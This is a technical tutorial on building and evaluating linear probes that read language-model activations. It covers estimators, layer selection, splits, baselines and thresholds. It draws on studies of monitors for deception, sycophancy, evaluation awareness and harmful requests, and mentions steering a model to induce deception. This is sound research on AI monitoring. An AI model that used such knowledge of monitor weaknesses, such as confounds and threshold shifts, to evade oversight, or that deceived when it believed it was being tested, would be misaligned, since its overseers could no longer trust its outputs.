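# Designing a linear probe: difference of means or logistic regression, and which layer and tokens to read

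## What a linear probe is and which choices define it

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property can be almost anything with a label, such as whether a statement is true, a request is harmful or a reply is deceptive. The probe does not change the model. It takes one vector of these numbers, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

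Much of the current interest in probes comes from monitoring. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag requests for help with cyber-attacks, and report that their findings informed probes now running in the public version of Google's Gemini. Probes are attractive for monitoring because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, since they read internal numbers that the model computes anyway. Having a second language model read every conversation could double that cost. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also covers safety monitoring, along with probes that predict, while a model is still working through a maths problem, whether its final answer will be correct.

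Other researchers are less interested in a probe's classifications than in its direction, because adding that direction to the model's internal numbers can change what the model writes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use the same directions to both detect and induce deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Researchers also use probes to test what a model represents. Probing studies had found that true and false statements separate cleanly inside large models, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer toy model to show one way this separation could arise. Their network first memorized individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones.

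### From a sentence to a score

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." in experiments on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits this statement into tokens, roughly one per word and one for the full stop. It then looks up a vector for each token. Each vector contains 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in the two largest models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

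The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as follows, leaving out the normalization steps:

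$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running total after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and most probes read it. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation. A model with 40 layers therefore produces 320 residual-stream activations for an eight-token sentence, and a probe normally uses only one or a few of them.

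The choice of token matters a good deal because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The activation over "Chicago" therefore cannot reflect the claim about Canada, which comes later in the sentence. The whole claim is available at "Canada" and at the full stop. Marks and Tegmark read the activation over the full stop, after layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. We call this activation x.

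The probe consists of a vector w, with one weight for each entry of x, and a number b. Its score is w·x + b. For an invented example with three entries instead of several thousand, suppose x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (−1, 0.5, 1.2) and b = 0.4. The score is then −2 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −1.5. If w points from false towards true and the threshold is zero, the probe correctly labels the Chicago statement "false". Many probes also pass the score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to get something like a probability. Here it gives about 0.18 for "true".

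The threshold can be adjusted, and zero is often a poor choice. A monitor that raises false alarms on ordinary traffic is useless in practice, so Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold on separate validation data and give false alarms the most weight.

Geometrically, the vector w is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the score depends only on how far x lies along that arrow. As Tsatsos points out, moving x in any direction perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. So an activation can hold any amount of information about grammar, sentence length or geography, and that information affects the score only if it isn't perpendicular to w. A nuisance feature is a property other than the target that also varies in the activations. For a truth probe, one example is whether the sentence is about a city or a Spanish word.

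A linear probe assumes that a single direction in a model's activations can represent a concept such as truth. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proven. A weaker version covers only some concepts. For truth, there is at least some direct evidence. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the two larger LLaMA-2 models along the two directions in which the activations varied most, and true and false statements from simple datasets formed visibly separate groups.

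### The four choices

To obtain w, somebody collects labelled examples, records the model's activations on them and computes a direction. Four decisions shape the result.

The estimator is the rule that turns labelled activations into w. Difference of means subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, while logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the labels.

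Regularization strength, which difference of means does not have, controls how heavily fitting penalizes large weights. It matters because builders often have only a few hundred labelled examples, while each activation has thousands of entries. With so many more weights than examples, a fitted classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly, and it can do so by relying on chance patterns in the sample.

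The remaining choices are which layer and which tokens to read. A probe that reads several tokens also needs a rule for combining them, known as token pooling. The table lists the choices made in three of the works above.

| Work | Property | Estimator | Regularization | Layer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | truth of short statements | difference of means, compared with logistic regression and an unsupervised method | none for difference of means | 15 in LLaMA-2-13B | the full stop |
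| Tsatsos | harmfulness of a request | logistic regression | C = 1 | the layer that separated held-out training prompts best | average over the last 8 tokens |
| Bajwa and Poesio | deception, high stakes, sycophancy | difference of means and logistic regression | λ = 10 for logistic regression | the layer that detected best in cross-validation | last token, average, or a learned weighting |

(λ multiplies the penalty, and C is its inverse, so a larger C means weaker regularization.)

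No two rows match, and there may be no single best combination of choices. Bajwa and Poesio found, on one model, that the best pooling rule and the best layer changed with the behaviour and the data. The best layer for steering the model with a direction could also be much earlier than the best layer for detecting the behaviour with it.

### Where the method comes from

Probing is older than today's language models. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016) did much to establish the present sense of the word "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier at every layer they examined in image classifiers, and compared these probes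 to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

A deeper layer cannot hold more information about an image than the image itself does, a fact known as the data processing inequality. But the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth, and a probe's accuracy should still be read as a measure of that ease. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the property.

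As probing spread through language research, researchers raised a more serious objection. The model and the probe are trained separately, and Belinkov notes that nothing in the procedure checks whether the model uses what the probe finds. He cites experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied. The property was useless for the models' task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

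The same objection applies to work on truth and deception. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed even on statements as simple as ones containing "not". According to Bajwa and Poesio's history, probes for strategic deception and for high-stakes conversations followed in 2025. Researchers now also probe for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

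### Three criteria, and why they come apart

The easiest criterion to meet is accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, called in-distribution data. For example, Marks and Tegmark train a probe on 80% of their city statements and test it on the other 20%. High accuracy is harder to achieve on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source. An example is using the same city probe to classify "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true or false.

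Accuracy depends on the threshold, and a threshold that suits one probe or dataset may not suit another. Many papers therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also shortened to AUC). AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks a random true statement above a random false one nine times in ten. Chance is 0.5, so it is easy to overrate a weak score. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes reached a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and on two of them its confidence interval included chance.

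The third criterion is causal relevance, which means that changing the activation along w changes the model's output as a change in the property would. Testing this requires an intervention, in which an activation is altered partway through the computation and the output is observed. Marks and Tegmark, for example, ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that asked whether Toronto is in Canada, saved the activations, and pasted them one at a time into the run on the Chicago statement. Pasting over the end of the statement, among other places, pushed the answer towards "TRUE", which led them to read the activations at the full stop.

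A probe can do well on familiar data and badly on new data because of a confound, a nuisance feature that correlates with the label in the training data. In the city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with how probable LLaMA-2-70B finds the text. For example, "Chicago is in Canada" is both false and improbable. A probe that had learned only to detect probable text would seem to detect truth here. Adding "not" to the statements changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model still rates "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. The same probe would now tend to label true statements false and false statements true.

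Carefully chosen training data help, but not always enough. To detect harmful requests, Tsatsos trained probes on prompts written to defeat keyword detection, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" contrasted with "How can I kill a person?". On an independent benchmark, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Probes can fail even when the new data cover the same subject. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalized poorly to long ones.

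A probe can also be accurate even if its direction has little or no effect on the model's output, because many directions can separate two groups of activations and later layers may respond to few or none of them. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, so the activations contained information that the output did not reflect.

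*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. Of the 100 features best aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's True/False answer. Over five repetitions, removing the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers on average. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. The gap between shared and probe-only features is real but smaller than the paper's headline figures of up to 27% against 6%, and it comes from one probe on one model instructed to deceive.

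The gap may not matter for a monitor, which only needs the information to be present, but it matters a great deal for steering. Marks and Tegmark compared two probes that were trained on the same city statements and had very similar accuracy on Spanish translations. Adding the difference-of-means direction to LLaMA-2-13B moved its answers on false translations 77% of the way to its answers on true ones, while adding the logistic regression direction moved them only 13% of the way.

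A probe that classifies poorly can also yield a direction that changes the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that contained no facts, only likely or unlikely final words. These probes were poor at detecting truth overall and scored below chance on some datasets, but the difference-of-means direction from that text moved the model's answers on false translations 70% of the way. This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

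## Setting up a fair comparison of probe designs

Two probe designs often differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC, and a careless evaluation can create or hide a difference of that size. A builder therefore needs a sound evaluation before comparing estimators, layers or tokens. The main decisions are how to split the examples and which simple methods the probe has to beat.

### Splitting by source

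Examples from one source usually share a format, a vocabulary and a range of topics. If the test set is made the easiest way, by shuffling all the examples and setting some aside, a probe can do well on it just by detecting the source.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 public datasets to measure how much the train-test split matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. Logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time. On three other models, it fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

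Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could get the label right just by identifying the dataset. A classifier could identify the dataset from a final-layer activation 89% of the time. However, a gap of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy remained on five datasets that mixed the two classes. Part of the fall in AUROC may also come from the scoring. Fomin pools the scores of many probes, one for each held-out dataset. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the pooled AUROC can be lower even when each probe ranks the examples in its own dataset well.

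How to split the examples into training and test sets depends on what the probe should generalize to. If the examples come from templates such as "The city of X is in Y", all examples from one template should go on the same side of the split, and so should a statement and its opposite. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed code-writing models to predict whether a program would pass its tests. They kept all attempts at a problem in the same fold. They also ranked passing attempts only against failing attempts at the same problem, because otherwise a probe could score well by detecting which problems were easy.

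Material shared between the training and test sets doesn't always inflate the result, so its effect is worth checking. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) probed for whether a described case violates a regulation. In their data, 68% of test cases shared a rule with the training set. Restricting the test to unseen rules barely changed the average AUROC (0.962 against 0.956), but in one of the 20 regulatory domains the AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731.

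### Selecting on one set and testing on another

A builder who tries many layers and reports the best one is partly reporting luck. Suppose a probe is useless, with a true AUROC of 0.5, and the test set has 50 positives and 50 negatives. The measured AUROC then varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+\,n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.058$$

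Now suppose the builder tests ten such probes, one per layer, and their errors are effectively independent. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer should therefore reach about 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.058 ≈ 0.59, and about one time in three it will exceed 0.60. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Test set | Standard error | Expected best of 10 | Expected best of 40 |
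|---|---|---|---|
| 50 positives, 50 negatives | 0.058 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 200 positives, 200 negatives | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 positives, 1,000 negatives | 0.013 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so testing a probe at 40 layers amounts to far fewer than 40 independent tries. But builders often search over tokens and penalty strengths as well, which adds tries and can make a comparison of estimators unfair. For example, a builder with eight candidate penalties tries logistic regression eight times at each layer and difference of means only once. If the builder then reports the best score for each estimator, logistic regression has had more chances to score well by luck.

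The remedy is to use separate data for each step. Sadhu and colleagues used 40% of each domain's examples to fit the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold, and the last 20% for a single final test.

Many studies skip the separate selection set. Miglani and colleagues say that they did, and they report the highest AUROC over all layers. One of their probes, on the model DiffuCoder-7B, reached 0.842, against 0.838 for a simple measure of the model's own confidence. That comparison used only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the probe's score was a maximum over layers, so a lead of 0.004 is not good evidence that the probe is better. The researchers claim no consistent advantage for the probe. When they recomputed the layer curves for their six main models, the peak moved to a different layer in five of them, although the recomputation also handled the final layer differently.

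*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this bias directly in networks that read brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average over 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be worse.

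Even with clean splits, comparing estimators at a single layer can favour one of them. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer by cross-validation on the training data, which keeps the evaluation sets untouched, but they scored the layers with difference of means. This method takes little compute, and they checked it against a logistic regression curve. Still, different estimators can perform best at different layers, so a fair comparison selects the layer separately for each one.

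The selection set should also contain a different kind of data from the training set. If both come from the same source, selection will favour whichever layer best captures the shortcuts they share. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), ordinary validation picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B for two existing probes, and at those layers the probes were weak or near chance on most evaluations. Selecting on role-play data instead moved one probe from layer 4 to layer 22. This raised its AUROC on a persona evaluation from 0.645 to 0.862 but lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on a test designed to reverse a confound. An AUROC of 0.170 means the probe usually ranks examples in the wrong order, which suggests that it had learned the confound. Using a different kind of selection data therefore helps, but it can only expose problems that are present in that data.

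A dataset used to choose a layer is no longer new data, so the final test needs data from another source. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets, then used one further dataset to pick the best layer for each training set before moving on to validation. Fomin's comparison of four models, however, uses the layer and token that did best on the held-out datasets, so its lower figures are probably still slightly optimistic.

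The selection set also needs enough examples of each class. *PRISM* (2026) uses separate partitions for fitting, layer selection and final testing, but in one case the selection partition contained only two unsafe actions. The selected probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 96.9%, and those two examples carry half the weight in that average.

### What the probe has to beat

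Chance is often the wrong baseline for a probe, because a random direction can do much better than chance. Sadhu and colleagues ran random directions through the same search over 17 layers as their real probe, and these averaged an AUROC of 0.71.

The advantage a random direction gains from choosing the best layer doesn't disappear on new data, unlike that of the lucky layers in the worked example. The two classes can differ along many directions at once, so a random direction usually picks up a little of the real difference. It is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way, but choosing among layers favours those where it points the right way. The sensible baseline is therefore a random direction that goes through the same search as the probe. On that basis, the 0.952 that Sadhu and colleagues report for their probe compares with 0.71, not 0.50. For truthfulness and sentiment probes,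 random directions scored between 0.50 and 0.65 under the same procedure.

A builder can check the pipeline by shuffling the training labels and repeating every step, including layer selection. The resulting probe should score at chance on test data, and if it doesn't, information about the labels has probably leaked somewhere. The check is flawed when the examples come in pairs and the builder randomly swaps the labels within each pair. The swapped and unswapped pairs rarely cancel exactly, so the fitted direction keeps part of the true one. With n pairs, that part shrinks only as 1/√n, and for ten pairs it is typically about a third. The check also can't detect a confound, because shuffling breaks the confound's link to the label too.

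To detect confounds, a builder can train a classifier on the text alone, commonly using word counts that ignore order. On one public compliance benchmark, such a classifier scored 0.982, while Sadhu and colleagues' probe scored 0.784. When they held out whole datasets, both averaged 0.728. Before running their experiments, they had decided that the probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of 20 domains, and it did so in 11. The strongest simple baseline was usually a direction for positive or negative sentiment, fitted on film reviews.

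Another useful check is to delete the part of the input that the label is supposed to depend on. Sadhu and colleagues tested a probe that was meant to judge a case against a rule. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the rule and 0.955 when they removed it, so the probe had learned to recognize cases that sounded like violations.

Sometimes details of an experiment's setup already predict the label. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and tried to predict from activations which one the model would follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, a covariance-corrected difference-of-means probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier that saw only the type of conflict, how each instruction was phrased and which party gave each instruction reached 0.80, so the probe improved on it by 17 percentage points.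 Compared only with the shuffled-label control, which scored just under 0.50, the probe would have seemed to add 47 points.

Plain difference of means scored 0.81 on this model, which is respectable against chance but only one point above the same metadata baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.74 against 0.75 for the baseline, and on gpt-oss-20b both scored 0.77.

The 17 points may still overstate what the activations add. The metadata classifier gives each fact a separate weight, so it cannot learn combinations of facts, such as that a model follows the developer when the developer wants JSON but not when the user does. The activations may encode them. How far the signal extends to new conflicts is also unclear. On the two other models, probes trained on one category of instruction and tested on another averaged only 0.50 and 0.56.

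For probes that predict whether an answer is correct, the model's confidence is an obvious baseline because it takes almost no extra computation. In Miglani and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder, the average log probability of the generated text scored 0.703, compared with 0.677 for the probe.

### Balancing what cannot be removed

Some nuisance features are properties of the activation itself, such as its norm, or length. The score w·x scales with the norm of x, so if one class tends to have longer activations than the other, a probe may use that difference to separate them. A builder can't delete the norm, but can select training data in which it doesn't differ between the classes.

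In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when it learned something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sets of invented names, one set after another. Probes could tell the earliest names from the latest with over 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train the probes. This may be only because the model was more confident about recent names or had longer activation vectors for them.

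To test this, the researchers trained a model in just two stages and measured six statistics of each activation, including its norm and its largest entry. They divided the examples into bins according to these statistics and discarded examples until each bin held equal numbers from the two stages. They repeated the procedure with seven statistics of the model's output that reflect its confidence. They then trained new probes on the balanced data.

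Balancing discards data, and a smaller training set alone would make a probe worse. Dividing each of six statistics into 15 intervals creates over 11 million bins, so many examples can go unmatched. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore trained probes on random subsets of the same size for comparison. Balancing hurt more than random removal at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing confidence measures based on the model's longer continuations had a weak effect at most positions, lowering accuracy by several points. The study therefore rules out these statistics as a full explanation but not as a partial one, and it did not test others.

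### From ranking to a threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a deployed monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of negatives and positives are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 2.5 respectively. AUROC is then 0.96, but a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall (the share of positives that the monitor catches) of 57%.

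A builder who looks only at AUROC would miss a uniform shift in scores on new data, because the shift doesn't change their order. If every score rises by 1, AUROC is still 0.96, but the false positive rate at the old threshold rises to 9%. If every score falls by 1, false positives almost disappear, but recall drops to 20%.

The same threshold can produce very different false positive rates on different datasets. In Fomin's tests with whole datasets held out, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.4% of prompts in one benign dataset and 17.4% of emails in another. Sadhu and colleagues found that their direction kept some ability to rank cases from new datasets, but a threshold carried over from other data gave false positive rates as high as 77% to 94% at 95% recall. They recommend reusing the direction and resetting the threshold on local data.

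*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which covers monitors for AI agents, reports a milder case. On one benchmark, a threshold intended to allow at most 10% false positives flagged 14 of the 75 negatives in the test set, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test data had come from the same distribution, a result this bad would have had a probability of about 0.002.

Reliably setting a threshold for a low false positive rate also takes many negatives. If the threshold lies above all n calibration negatives, 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is below α requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That means 29 independent negatives for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Near-copies of one prompt count as one negative. One dataset in that study had 23 distinct templates for its negatives, too few even for the 10% target.

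Researchers who build monitors often report recall at a fixed false positive rate, usually 1%. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports this measure alongside AUROC. AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and nearly all of those rates are too high for a monitor to be practical. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, even a 1% false positive rate produces about 100 false alarms for each harmful conversation.

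But recall at 1% false positives also has a weakness if researchers use the test data to find the threshold that gives 1%, because they could not have set that threshold in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Its fuller evaluation sets the threshold on one collection of benign prompts and measures the false positive rate on another.

### When positives are scarce

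All these splits require a reasonable number of positive examples. For rare behaviour such as deliberate deception by a model, a builder may have only a few confirmed examples and thousands of ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* whether to use all the ordinary examples or only as many as there are positives.

Researchers trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's. The unbalanced training sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on the honesty benchmark. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC did not improve on spam and rose by 0.007 on honesty. These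 figures are averages over the five probe types with the highest AUROC, so they apply to the better designs rather than a typical one.

The comparison held the number of positives fixed, so the unbalanced sets were also much larger. The result supports keeping the extra negatives, but it doesn't show that imbalance itself helps. Tyagi and Heimersheim also weighted the loss of their linear probes so that the few positives counted as much as the many negatives.

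The benefit did not clearly carry over to new data. On text messages, the spam probes trained with 1 to 10 positives and all the negatives gained 0.012 in AUROC but lost 0.031 in recall at 1% false positives, a loss that measuring AUROC alone would have missed. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC fell by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. Builders who plan to use a monitor on a different kind of text therefore have little reason to expect an improvement.

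There are too few positives to set some aside for a separate selection set. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the layer and the regularization strength in advance for their main results, which avoids selection bias, but the values they fixed may be poor choices.

One of their probes looks like difference of means but is a different method. It takes the average activation of each class, ā⁺ and ā⁻, and scores a new activation x by whether its direction is closer to one average or the other:

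$$\cos(x,\bar a^+) - \cos(x,\bar a^-) = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\cdot\left(\frac{\bar a^+}{\lVert \bar a^+\rVert} - \frac{\bar a^-}{\lVert \bar a^-\rVert}\right)$$

Difference of means scores x by x·(ā⁺ − ā⁻). The cosine version scales both averages to length one before subtracting them, which changes the direction unless the averages had the same length. It also divides by the norm of x, which can change the ranking of examples even when the direction is the same. Its results therefore don't show how the standard difference of means performs with only a few positives, a test Tyagi and Heimersheim leave to future work.

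## Choosing the estimator: difference of means, discriminant analysis or logistic regression

Most linear probes get their direction from difference of means, logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adjusts the difference of means for how activations vary within each class. All three give the same direction on some data, but on other data the difference-of-means and LDA directions can be almost perpendicular. In that case, the better choice depends on how new data will differ from the training data and how many examples the builder has.

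### Three formulas

Let μ₊ be the average activation of the positive training examples and μ₋ the average of the negative ones. The difference-of-means direction is

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which probes for whether a question is rhetorical, describes this probe as training-free because it involves no optimization.

LDA multiplies the same difference by the inverse of a covariance matrix:

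$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

To compute Σ, a builder subtracts from each activation the average of its own class, then records the variance of every entry and the covariance of every pair of entries. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a class. The formula maximizes a ratio that the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1936, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives it in matrix form. For two classes it amounts to

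$$\frac{\big(w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)\big)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

The numerator is the squared difference between the two classes' average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class. This ratio does not require the activations to follow a particular distribution.

Logistic regression has no such formula. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, an algorithm searches for the w and b that minimize the log loss:

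$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\big)$$

A positive example with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, and one with a score of −2 adds 2.13. Raising a score from 2 to 5 lowers the sum by only 0.12, so examples that are already well on the correct side of the boundary have little influence on the fit. But in the two formulas that use averages, a distant example counts at least as much as any other.

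The estimators also differ in how they set the threshold. Logistic regression fits b together with w. Difference of means and discriminant analysis usually put the threshold halfway between the class averages when the classes are balanced. Marks and Tegmark get the same threshold by subtracting the dataset's average from every activation and setting b to zero.

### When the three agree

LDA is difference of means applied to whitened activations. As Marks and Tegmark point out, whitening, which multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction. The dot product of a whitened activation with the difference of the whitened class means is exactly its LDA score. If activations already vary equally in all directions within each class, whitening only changes the scale, so LDA and difference of means give the same direction.

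How far apart they can be depends on K, the ratio of the largest within-class variance in any direction to the smallest. A standard inequality due to Kantorovich gives

$$\cos\theta \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{K}}{1+K}$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions. With K = 5 the angle is at most 42°, but with K = 100 it can reach 79°. Activations with thousands of entries can easily have a K well above 100.

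LDA and logistic regression agree under a different condition. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that both classes have the same covariance Σ, and that they are equally common. The log odds that an activation x is positive are then the difference between two quadratic expressions:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \tfrac12 (x-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_-) - \tfrac12 (x-\mu_+)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_+)$$

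Both expressions contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so it cancels. What remains is linear in x:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = (\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}$$

Logistic regression models the log odds as w·x + b, so it can match the true probabilities exactly with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The true probabilities minimize the expected log loss, so with unlimited data logistic regression finds the LDA direction. Marks and Tegmark prove a version of this result, but their theorem fixes the length of w at one during the minimization. The result doesn't hold in general under that constraint, because limiting the length of w acts like a penalty and can change its direction.

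*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that, under the same Gaussian assumptions, no score has a higher AUROC than LDA's. This includes nonlinear scores, so if a small neural network beats LDA on plentiful data, the Gaussian assumptions are wrong for that data.

If the two classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms in the log odds do not cancel, and LDA and logistic regression generally give different directions even with unlimited data. Logistic regression makes a weaker assumption than LDA because it requires only that the log odds be linear, which is also true for some non-Gaussian distributions, but it may need more data to benefit.

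### Logistic regression on separable data

Real training sets are usually small enough for a fitted classifier to separate them perfectly. When activation vectors have far more entries than there are training examples, the training activations are very likely to be linearly independent (*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, 2021), so some weight vector w satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every example.

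On such data the log loss has no minimum. Once w puts every example on the right side, doubling w lowers the loss, and doubling it again lowers the loss further. The weights grow without limit for as long as the algorithm runs, so the useful question is which direction they settle into. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered it for gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps,

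$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example, and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. A support vector machine without a penalty for errors finds the same direction.

This happens because the loss on a correctly classified example falls exponentially with its score. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the remaining loss and so determine how the weights change. The final direction is therefore a weighted sum of these examples. Moving a distant example even further from the boundary changes the difference of means but not the maximum-margin direction. One mislabelled example among several hundred barely changes the difference of means,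 but it can change the maximum-margin direction a lot, because that direction must separate the examples by their given labels, including the wrong one.

Gradient descent converges slowly to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost every dataset, the error in the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so a run of a million steps has about half the error of a run of a thousand. The loss shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/t, and is soon close to zero. Two people who both report "unpenalized logistic regression" may therefore have quite different directions because one stopped training earlier. They may also differ because of the optimizer, since adaptive methods such as Adam, a standard choice for neural networks, need not approach the maximum-margin direction.

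Adding a small penalty on the squared length of w restores a single solution that doesn't depend on the optimizer. As the penalty approaches zero, the solution's direction also approaches the maximum-margin direction, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and colleagues (2004). A very large penalty moves the direction towards the difference of means instead.

Even without a penalty, the maximum-margin direction can be close to the difference of means. If the centred activations of different examples are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, the shortest w that satisfies all the margin constraints is almost proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ. For balanced classes, that sum points along the difference of means. But sentences from one template share much of their content, so their activations are unlikely to be nearly perpendicular.

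### Why a good classifier can miss the feature direction

Marks and Tegmark proposed difference of means for truth probes because of what they saw as a weakness in logistic regression. Suppose a model represents truth along a direction θₜ and some other feature along θ_f, and the two directions aren't perpendicular. Also suppose that the other feature varies independently of truth in the training data. An activation is then

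$$x = y\,\theta_t + f\,\theta_f + \text{noise}$$

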